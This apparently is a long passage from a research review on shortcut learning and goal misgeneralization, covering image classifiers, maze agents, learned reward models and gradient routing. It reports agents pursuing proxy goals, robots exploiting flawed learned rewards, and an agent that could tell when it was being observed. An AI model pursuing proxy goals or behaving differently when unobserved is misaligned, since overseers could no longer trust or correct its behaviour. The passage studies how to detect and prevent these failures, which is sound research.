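The differences between the kinds of cue were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, meaning that the extra training term kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. They suggest that the model partly forgot which answers were common in training, which helped because the test had different common answers. Consistent with this, accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On a dataset where the common answers were the same in training and testing, training with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

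A test of the explanation removed visual cues altogether. It added a term that pushed the model to score every possible answer zero, and applied that term to a fixed 1% of the training data. This crude method reached 48.9%.

Training with human cues made the models more sensitive to relevant regions than training with useless cues did. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. Without the random cues as a comparison, the gain of 8 or 9 points would have looked like good evidence that the models had learned to rely on the right regions.

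### The reply from VisFIS

*VisFIS* was partly a response to this result. Ying and colleagues trained question-answering models with the four objectives together and ran the same check with random cues. One of their datasets consists of computer-generated scenes with exact records of which objects each question concerns. On this dataset, when the common answers changed, an ordinary model scored 36.8%, the model with correct cues 43.8%, and the one with random cues 33.3%, so the improvement depended on the content of the cues. A model trained on randomly chosen parts of each image scored 39.1%, so part of the improvement was possible without cues.

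They then examined about 4 million individual predictions to see when a plausible explanation goes with a correct answer. They measured how faithful each explanation was by keeping only the features it ranked highest and checking whether the model stayed confident, then removing those features and checking whether its confidence fell. Among the predictions with the most faithful explanations, the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility made essentially no difference.

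This makes sense, because a faithful explanation that points at the right object is evidence that the model used the object, while an unfaithful one isn't evidence of much. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a correlation, though. Easy questions might produce both correct answers and faithful explanations.

Average plausibility was far less informative, with a correlation with accuracy across models of only 0.14 (margin of error 0.19). The model with all four objectives was the most accurate, yet its explanations agreed less with the human marks than the ordinary model's did (rank correlation 0.23 versus 0.29).

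Results on question answering may be so hard to interpret partly because of the tests themselves. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) checked whether models could pass such tests without using the relevant parts of the image. On a larger dataset built like those in *VisFIS*, a standard model answered 44.6% of questions correctly after the change in common answers. By their measure, about two thirds of these answers did not rely on the relevant regions. They then built a harder test by altering the relevant object, for example turning a cat into a dog, while keeping the question the same. Correct answers without proper use of the image fell to between 4% and 6% of all questions for the four models trained in the usual way.

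Ying and colleagues also asked whether a developer could predict performance under changed conditions from measurements on ordinary data. The correlation with that performance was 0.86 for plain accuracy and 0.33 for accuracy on images with only the relevant features. Adding the second measurement to plain accuracy didn't improve the prediction. This is a reason not to replace a test that randomises the shortcut with tests on partial images. But plain accuracy may be a poor guide when a shortcut is strong. In the 2026 experiments, models that relied less on the shortcut often did worse on ordinary test images.

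### How far the 2026 results support it

The 2026 results support Ying and colleagues' more cautious claim, that plausibility alone is weak evidence about a model's decisions. They give less support to the hope that correcting explanations will improve accuracy. In *VisFIS*, the alignment objective on its own raised accuracy under changed conditions by 4.8 points, slightly more than training on the relevant features alone (4.1 points). In the later study, training on foreground-only images was clearly better. One possible reason for the difference is that the question-answering models in *VisFIS* received a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, so each importance score applied to a whole object.

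Fidelity was also hard to use as a deciding test. The explanation-correcting objectives sometimes raised it, mainly for gradient-based explanations of the convolutional network. Training on foreground-only images often lowered it for the same network. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, this training improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the object, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods.

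Dembinsky and colleagues found the same with a 95% patch when they used all four objectives. Accuracy with a random patch rose, the network relied more on the object, and the explanations became much more plausible but less faithful. The researchers suggest that training had shifted the explanations towards the object more than it had shifted the decisions. Fidelity scores may also be higher for models that use small cues. If a network relies on a patch, blanking a few pixels changes its answer. A network that relies on a whole coat may keep its answer until much of the coat is blanked, even if its explanation is accurate.

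The 2026 study compares averages over whole models, so it doesn't directly test the *VisFIS* finding about individual predictions. Testing that would require grouping the predictions by fidelity and checking, within each group, whether those with more plausible explanations were more often correct once the shortcut was random.

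## Checking whether the model has moved to another shortcut

A model that has stopped using one shortcut may make more mistakes by relying on another. Several cues usually predict the label in training, and training rewards the model for using any that remain. Li and colleagues call this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

### Why another cue takes over

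In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) works out when this happens in a simple linear model. Suppose a classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars. In training, the car's body indicates the right class 90% of the time. The background and an object beside the car each do so 95% of the time, and the three cues err independently.

The best linear model adds ln(p/(1 − p)) for each cue that points to the correct class and subtracts it for each cue that points to the wrong one, where p is the probability that the cue is right. This amount is 2.20 for the body and 2.94 for each of the other cues. The model is right whenever the total is positive. The table gives the totals for images in which the body points to the correct class.

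| Test images | All cues in use | Background suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the car | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Only the background is misleading | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Only the object is misleading | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Both are misleading | −3.69 | −0.75 |

Suppressing the background makes the model fail on cars with a misleading object, which it used to classify correctly. The object's weight is 2.94 in both columns, but the background no longer helps to outweigh it. A larger drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model gives the other cue more weight. If the body were right 97% of the time, its evidence would outweigh the object's, and suppressing the background alone would be enough.

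The weight a model gives to a remaining cue can also grow. If the background and the object always appear together in training, a model may split the weight between them. If it is trained without the background, only the object can provide that evidence, so the object gets the full weight.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains why for language models trained on pairs of responses. An irrelevant feature that tends to accompany a good one also helps predict which response wins. The remedy it describes is to add pairs that differ only in irrelevant features and pick each winner at random.

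### Varying each cue separately

The same idea works as a test:

1. List the known cues, and find a way to change each one while leaving the rest of the input alone.
2. Before applying the restriction, measure accuracy on ordinary inputs, with each cue misleading on its own, and with several misleading at once. With k two-valued cues there are 2ᵏ combinations.
3. Apply the restriction and repeat the measurements on the same inputs.
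4. Compare the drop in accuracy for every cue, including those that the restriction did not target.

Matched inputs make the comparison cleaner. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) builds pairs of images that show the same car and object but have backgrounds from different classes. Text is harder to edit, so *UNMASK* (2026) begins with an easier screen that uses real examples. It takes texts that contain a cue but whose label contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier gives the label associated with the cue more often than it does when the cue is absent.

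The test should also record how much the model's score changes, because counting changed answers can miss a cue when other cues support the same answer. In the car example, reversing the object changes the total by 5.89 whether or not the background is in use, so the object's weight hasn't changed. When Alavi trained image classifiers with eight shortcuts at once, reversing any one of them rarely changed an answer, because the other seven still favored the original answer. A test based on changed answers found nothing to correct in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight shortcuts.

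A benchmark that tests only one shortcut can't show whether a model has moved to another. The original Waterbirds test, for example, varies only the background. If a model has moved from backgrounds to watermarks, its score improves as long as the test images have no watermarks or have watermarks that still match the label.

### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset in 2023 to check whether a model has moved to another shortcut. Each image has a car in the centre, an object to its right and a background behind them. Urban cars include sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars include trucks and vans. The background is also either urban or country, such as an alley or a forest road, and so is the object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only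 one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains every combination of car, background and object equally often.

The table shows accuracy on the training mix and how many percentage points accuracy falls when one or both cues are wrong. EIIL uses a partly trained model to guess which images contradict a shortcut. Group DRO gives more weight to the group of images with the highest loss, so it needs group labels.

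| Training | Accuracy | Drop: background wrong | Drop: object wrong | Drop: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| EIIL, guessing after one pass through the data | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, guessing after two passes | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
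| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With ordinary training, the drop when both cues are wrong is far larger than the combined drops when only one is wrong. The simple linear model behaves the same way, because either cue can make up for the other.

Group DRO reduced the accuracy drop for whichever cue had labels and more than doubled it for the other. Worst-group accuracy, the usual summary, would not have shown this, because the worst group is normally the one where both cues are wrong, and accuracy on that group improved whichever cue had labels.

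EIIL's results depended on when it made its guesses. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time, so the guesses mostly identified images with the wrong background. After two passes, both figures were about 71%, and EIIL reduced reliance on the object but increased reliance on the background.

### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

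Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently from the websites of carton factories. When the researchers put a similar transparent watermark on every validation image, the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. The wording hardly seemed to matter, since their watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut".

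They then tried to stop models from relying on watermarks, texture and background in ImageNet. Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy drop on one texture test from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Altering backgrounds also increased the watermark's effect. This evidence is weaker than the UrbanCars results because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so 6 points is three images. Many of the other increases they count as amplified shortcuts are below 10%.

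### Last Layer Ensemble

Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, requires a way to alter each known shortcut, but no labels saying which training images contain it:

1. Make altered versions of the training images, with one kind of alteration for each shortcut.
2. Train a separate final layer for each kind of alteration and another for the original images. All of them use the same features from the rest of the network.
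3. Train one more layer to recognise which kind of alteration an image has had.
4. For a new image, combine the final layers' outputs, giving more weight to those whose alteration the image seems to resemble.

Separate layers help because alterations can interfere with one another. For instance, changing an image's texture can make its watermark stand out more. On ImageNet, the method reduced the accuracy drop caused by watermarks from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the drop caused by texture changes from 69.4 to 61.0, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. When the final layers were simply averaged, the watermark drop was 17.8 points.

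The method reduced every drop, though the texture drop remained very large. On UrbanCars, the researchers also chose when to stop training by checking performance on the worst group in a labelled validation set, which a developer may not have.

### Several shortcuts in a transformer

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce a transformer's reliance on several shortcuts without identifying any of them. They observed that models are often overconfident when using shortcuts, so they first trained a model with an extra penalty on confident mistakes. They then trained a second model to copy the first one's output probabilities and attention weights. During this stage, they hid a random 10% of image patches or 20% of words from the attention comparison to keep the second model from concentrating on one region.

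They tested the method on photographs to which they had added watermarks, using a large vision transformer. The table gives its accuracy.

| Test images | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Same cues as in training | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Random backgrounds | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| Random watermarks | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| Both random | 74.2% | 78.7% |

Accuracy remained far below 98% in all three altered conditions, but it improved in each, so there is no sign that the model simply swapped backgrounds for watermarks. The ordinary model also did slightly better with both cues random than with only the watermark random, which suggests that these test sets separate the cues less cleanly than UrbanCars does.

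The results for text were more mixed. One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and models often label questions as duplicates if they share many words. On question pairs chosen so that this shortcut fails, accuracy on non-duplicates rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on true duplicates fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model labeling more pairs as non-duplicates.

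### When a penalty on weights favours the shortcut

A common way to discourage shortcuts is to penalise large weights. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested this with artificial data. The outcome was a weighted sum of two known causes and two "unknown concepts", meaning real causes that nobody had identified. A fifth variable, the shortcut, had no effect on the outcome and became random in the test data.

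They penalised the weights on the unknown concepts and the shortcut together, because in practice a developer could not tell them apart. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. The results depended on how they had made the shortcut:

- When it was correlated only with the known concepts, both penalties worked. The known concepts already provided everything the shortcut did, and using them cost nothing.
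- When it was correlated with the unknown concepts and some of the known ones, both penalties increased the model's dependence on it.
- When it was a noisy copy of the outcome, neither penalty reduced the dependence.

A penalty can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the correct prediction is U₁ + U₂, where both are unknown concepts, and the shortcut S is almost exactly (U₁ + U₂)/√2. With enough data, ordinary regression gives S no weight. But a model that gives S some weight can make nearly the same predictions and incur a smaller penalty.

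| Weight on U₁ | Weight on U₂ | Weight on S | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is smallest when the shortcut has all the weight, because one variable then replaces two. The L2 penalty is smallest when all three variables share the weight. Hong and colleagues claim to prove that an L2 penalty cannot increase the shortcut's weight, but this example and their own experiment both contradict that. Their derivation shows that certain combinations of weights shrink, but an individual weight can still grow.

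One penalty worked in all three cases. It weights each variable in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the outcome. However, the researchers set these estimates to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other variable, which amounts to specifying which variable is the shortcut.

The penalties were also less reliable outside this simple setting. In a small neural network, they stopped working even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. On real sentence pairs in which negation words predicted the answer, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also made predictions worse.

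### Five methods under one protocol

Papers on correction methods use different data and tuning, so their results are hard to compare. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) applied five correction methods to the same biased classifiers. They used nine sets of images, including faces, tissue samples and ovarian follicles. Eight of the sets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and in these the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images of at least one class. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

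The table averages the results over the nine datasets. The four methods that need shortcut labels received correct ones.

| Method | How it works | What people provide | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Shortcut labels | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with a high loss | Shortcut labels | 71.3% | 48.4% |
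| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from a layer's activations | Shortcut labels | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Shortcut labels | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Adds edited images that fooled the classifier | A teacher to classify them | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD edits each image just enough to change the classifier's answer. If the teacher judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert, but here it was a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. On one set of tissue images, accuracy on the worst group fell with CFKD from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR probably did worse than it could have because it had to reuse images that the classifier had already learned.

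The shortcuts here were unusually strong. In a test on altered digits, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found that correction methods helped substantially only when the association between shortcut and class exceeded 85%.

Shortcut labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender also tried to produce them by clustering the classifiers' explanation maps. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, even with a person inspecting the clusters. Some clusters reflected other cues, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour in some face images.

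The study deliberately included only one shortcut in each dataset, so its scores can't show whether a correction made the model rely more on the black bar or the background colour. The researchers had no labels to check this with.

### When the cues are known and separable

Suppressing one shortcut doesn't always strengthen another. With labels for both cues in UrbanCars, one method in the 2023 study reduced the accuracy drop to 2.2 points when the background was wrong, 1.0 when the object was wrong, and zero when both were wrong, but it also lowered accuracy on the training mix to 89.0%.

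Alavi later got better results by editing images directly. In one experiment, bird photographs had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising only the background in training lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 98.2%. On UrbanCars, suitable edits closed all three gaps and raised the worst group's accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%.

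But the edits have to cover the right cues. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, randomising only four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where some but not all of the other four were misleading.

The edits must also leave the intended feature unchanged. Randomising only the background gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%, but this fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edited bird photographs contained a bird of the wrong class. Automatic editing is still unreliable. With edits from a generative model, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars reached only 72.0%. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

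### When a cue is unknown

Researchers can't vary a cue independently unless they know what it is. They also can't tell from training data alone which features are shortcuts, as in the example of the stars and moons.

Some methods, such as training successive models on different rules, can suggest cues to test, but the suggestions may be incomplete. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that finding a group of images on which a model fails doesn't show whether the cause is one cue, several cues or a lack of relevant evidence. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a detection measure that can miss a shortcut if the network learns another one earlier.

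Testing a model on data from a new source can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. If a pneumonia classifier does badly on scans from a new hospital, it may be relying on a cue that has changed, or the scans may be harder to read. If it does well, it may still be using a shortcut that works at that hospital but could fail at another.

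## Checking what the agent pursues in new situations

Changing one cue at a time shows which features an agent responds to, but not which goal it pursues. To distinguish an agent that hoards keys from one that collects only the keys it needs, a developer has to test them in situations where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour.

### The goal-conflict test

1. Name the intended goal and a proxy goal that would have earned nearly the same reward in training.
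2. Build situations in which the agent can reach either one, but not both by the same route.
3. Check that the agent is still competent there.
4. Record whether it reaches the intended goal, the proxy or neither.
5. Run the same situations before and after the restriction.

One of the tasks Abdel Sadek and colleagues built is a good model for this kind of test. A mouse searches a maze for cheese, which lies on a dish in most training mazes. The test mazes put the cheese and the dish in different places. An episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either one, so each run records a single choice. CoinRun has no such rule, so agents there could ignore the game's goal and still pick up many coins.

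The researchers checked the agents' competence by scoring them in mazes where the cheese was still on the dish, and in the test mazes as if reaching the dish earned the reward. Agents that rarely reached the cheese in the test did well on both measures, so they could still navigate and were heading for the dish. Some random mazes have no path to the cheese, so even a perfect agent would fall short of the maximum score. To estimate a realistic score, the researchers also trained agents only on mazes from the test distribution.

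The competence check matters most after developers restrict what an agent perceives. Suppose an agent reached the cheese in 20% of test mazes, the dish in 75% and neither in 5%. After its developers mask part of the input, the figures are 22%, 30% and 48%. The agent now reaches the dish, which is the proxy, less than half as often, but mainly because it fails to reach either object in many more mazes.

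Testing each object in only one position is not enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also took a task in which the cheese was usually in the top left corner and moved the cheese to 122 places in the same maze. Some agents reached it in most places but failed to reach it in others. Some goals are hard to describe as reaching a place. For a version of the keys-and-chests task, the researchers instead counted how many keys the mouse carried in mazes with ten keys and only three chests, where a fourth key is useless.

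If a policy is simple enough, a developer may be able to identify the proxy by reading the policy before running any test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent had learned to cross a grid where the lava stayed in one place and the goal was always in the top right corner. Its rules were to keep an empty space on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava, and neither rule refers to the goal. Most agents are large neural networks, though, and the developer needs to test those.

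### Choices between 276 pairs of objects

A test built around a single conflict checks for only one proxy. Brown and Young tested their maze agents much more broadly. They trained each agent to reach one object, such as a red cross, in mazes that changed every episode. They then trained some of the agents further with a different object as the goal. Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24, which included a colour and two shapes that had never served as a goal. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps.

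Training had never taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could easily have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores picked out the object that the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties. With this much consistency, it seems fair to describe the agents as having goals in the behavioural sense.

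The agents often learned goals other than the ones the researchers had rewarded. A reward for reaching a red cross fits "go to red things" as well as "go to crosses". Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But there were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

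Agents also kept goals they had learned early. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it came to value the new one. Agents trained on one red object and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than agents trained on the red cross alone.

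### The latent-variable model

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten numbers and predicts the agent's preferences from its training history alone.

In the model, each feature has a value, and the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. An agent that faces objects a and b reaches a with probability

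e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal's total value reaches a target, 1/τ, and then stops. If w₀ is the list of ten numbers before a stage of training and φ marks the features of the goal, then the list after training is

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

1/τ − φ·Sw₀ is the shortfall, or how far the goal's current value is below the target. The matrix S determines how the shortfall is divided among the features. Features that the network learns easily receive a larger share, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

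A simplified example shows how an old goal survives. Suppose the target is 2, every value starts at 0, and the shortfall is always split equally between a goal's colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of a red cross | Value of a red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. It needs only 1 more, and half of that goes to red. The agent ends up preferring its old goal, the red diamond, and would reach it first in 59% of mazes that contain both, compared with 36% for the red cross. But when a red cross is the only object in the maze, this agent goes to it as reliably as the first agent does.

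The real model uses the same 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The constants account for the exception with the red diamond, because they assign about two thirds of the value learned from a red cross to the shape, but more than half of the value learned from a red diamond to the colour. The model's average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all three outcomes are equally likely. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages fairly well.

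The evidence that the order of the training stages matters is weaker. A version of the model that ignored order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's, while a version that considered only the last stage had an error of 0.204. This suggests that earlier training matters a good deal, but the order of the stages matters less. All the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm, with only one training run for each history.

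### Restrictions imposed late

Brown and Young did not test masks or penalties, but their model implies that adding one after the agent has learned a goal may not remove what it already values. Suppose the intended goal is a cross of any colour, but the agent has trained on red crosses, so red and cross each have a value of 1. Its developers notice the problem and hide all colours for the rest of training. The value of a cross rises to 2, but the value of red stays at 1 because no later episode involves it.

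This is harmless as long as the mask stays on. If the agent later sees colours again, it will choose a red diamond over a blue cross, or over doing nothing, 24% of the time, compared with 11% if the mask had been there from the start.

When a maze contains a second, unrewarded object, each update in the model also lowers the values of that object's features, and lowers them more the more often the agent would choose the object. Late training with blue crosses as the goal and red diamonds as the alternative would therefore lower the value of red. A mask that hides this conflict from the agent removes the episodes that could have this effect.

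Reward during training is a poor guide to whether an agent has lost an old goal. Reward usually dropped when the second stage began and then recovered. For some agents it did not drop, because the new goal contained a feature they already pursued, so a developer watching only their reward would have seen nothing to correct.

### When conflicts are rare

Showing the agent conflicts between the two goals works only if training contains enough of them. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues described earlier shows that a policy that always pursues the proxy can be near-optimal in training if α, the share of levels that distinguish the goals, is small enough. If a share β of the levels in deployment distinguish the goals, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C in each of them, such a policy can fall short by more than βC in deployment. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, it loses at most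 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.72 in deployment.

Their second theorem concerns a different training objective. The regret of a policy in a level is the best return that any policy could achieve there minus the policy's own return. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest regret when an adversary chooses the mix of levels. The argument is short:

1. A policy that does the best possible thing in every level has zero regret whatever the adversary chooses.
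2. A policy within ε of this ideal therefore has a regret of at most ε even under the worst mix.
3. The mix of levels in deployment can't be worse than the worst mix, so the policy's regret there is at most ε as well.

A mouse that always goes to the dish cannot satisfy this objective unless ε is large, because the adversary would give it mazes with the cheese somewhere else, however rare those mazes were to begin with.

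The guarantee requires that the adversary can find or create such levels, and that the reward is correct in them. The first step also assumes that the agent can see everything it needs to act well in each level, which a mask may prevent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the bound then has to include the lowest worst-case regret any policy could achieve with the information available to the agent. In the earlier example of a target and a light, hiding the target makes this regret one half, the same as guessing, because the adversary can choose how often the light is on the wrong side.

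It also matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than simply minimising the agent's reward. When the researchers had it minimise reward in the corner task, about 80% of the mazes it kept had no path to the cheese, and the agents learned very little.

Regret-based methods only approximate the objective. They keep a collection of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those repeatedly, and the more advanced methods also edit levels to make new ones. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, produced the wrong goal in the corner and keys tasks until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals, while about 1% was enough in the dish task. With regret-based training, 1% was also enough in the corner task. The best version, which could calculate the highest possible return in each maze exactly, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested,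 down to 0.001%.

When the same method had to estimate the highest possible return instead of calculating it exactly, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. It used the agent's best score so far in each level as the estimate. The agent rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated its regret there. Developers of real systems will usually have to estimate too, since they rarely know the best achievable return. Longer ordinary training is only a limited substitute. In the dish task, it eventually led to the right goal when 0.1% of levels distinguished the goals, but at lower shares it still fell short even with 7.5 times as much training.

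### The dish in one channel or several

The dish task also provides the most direct evidence on whether perception affects the goal an agent learns. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, each filled with zeros and ones. One channel marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the dish six identical channels to make the proxy more tempting. They then repeated training with different numbers of dish channels.

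With a single channel for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust when the cheese and the dish were in different places in only a few mazes. With extra channels, ordinary training was significantly more likely to produce an agent that went to the dish. Regret-based training performed about the same whatever the number of channels.

Each extra channel is a copy of the first, so hiding the copies would withhold no information from the agent. Neither the identical-histories argument nor the data-processing inequality would therefore predict any change. Hiding the copies would still make the agent more likely to learn the intended goal, plausibly because the copies speed up learning about the dish. If a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the weights on six identical inputs receive identical updates, so the network's response to the dish can grow six times as fast as its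 response to the cheese.

The way an agent perceives a proxy can influence which goal it learns, at least when training barely distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. When training included enough cases where the two conflicted, the form of the input hardly mattered. The experiment used one small task, and the researchers varied how prominent the proxy was without ever hiding it completely. Still, the result suggests that a restriction could help by making a proxy harder to learn, even if the agent can still perceive it.

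### Restricting what the reward model sees

Perception can also shape a goal through the reward. The reward was correct in CoinRun and the maze tasks, but a reward model trained on human preferences has its own inputs and can learn to reward the wrong thing.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they used a known true reward to generate about 52,000 comparisons between pairs of episodes, trained a reward model on these comparisons, and then trained an agent on the reward model. The table compares this agent with one trained on the true reward.

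| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models were accurate on episodes like those they had learned from, but the agents found behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons. In the reaching task, fast joint movement had been slightly correlated with reward, so the arm folded up and spun. To check whether the agents had just trained badly, Tien and colleagues scored both agents with the reward model. It gave the failing agent a higher score than the successful one in all three tasks, so the fault lay in the learned reward. Goal-conflict tests on agents with learned rewards should include the same comparison, because otherwise an agent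 that competently pursues a bad reward looks the same as one that has misgeneralized a good reward.

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. Success rose almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, that the researchers removed from the reward model.

Masking inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the main problem involved an input the reward model needed. The spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the reward model learned to favour positions further along the direction of approach rather than closer to the mouth. The robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and sometimes behind it. No mask could fix this without hiding where the mouth was. Comparisons that include spoons behind the head would address the problem more directly.

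Hiding relevant inputs was much worse. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the agent succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had all the information the preferences depended on. When the reward model received no information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time. So the agent could do the task without seeing the food, but the reward model couldn't learn what the person wanted without that information. A developer who restricts inputs to prevent bad goals should consider separately what the agent and the reward model each need to observe.

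### Restricting what the data can change

Another approach leaves perception alone and restricts which parts of the network each example can modify. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace the output h of a chosen layer with

m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h),

where stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the training signal. The network's output is the same for any m. If m is 1 the example trains the network as usual, and if m is 0 it can't change anything that produced h. By choosing m separately for different kinds of examples and parts of the network, developers can steer what each part learns.

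One experiment tested this on an agent in a five-by-five grid with two targets, a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to go to the diamond. In some episodes, the developers could not see which target it had reached, and the agent could see which targets were being observed.

The network had two modules, one for each target, and a gate that mixed their outputs. Reaching either target earned the same reward. When the agent reached an observed diamond, the update changed only the diamond module and trained the gate to use it. Reaching an observed ghost did the same for the ghost module. In unobserved episodes, the update applied to the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost module.

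The resulting agent headed for the diamond even when nobody was observing. With 5% of targets under observation, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. It had some success even at 1%. Stable results required both the separate modules and the routing. The agent still walked into ghosts on its shortest path to a diamond, which suggests that switching off the module removed its tendency to seek ghosts but didn't teach it to avoid them.

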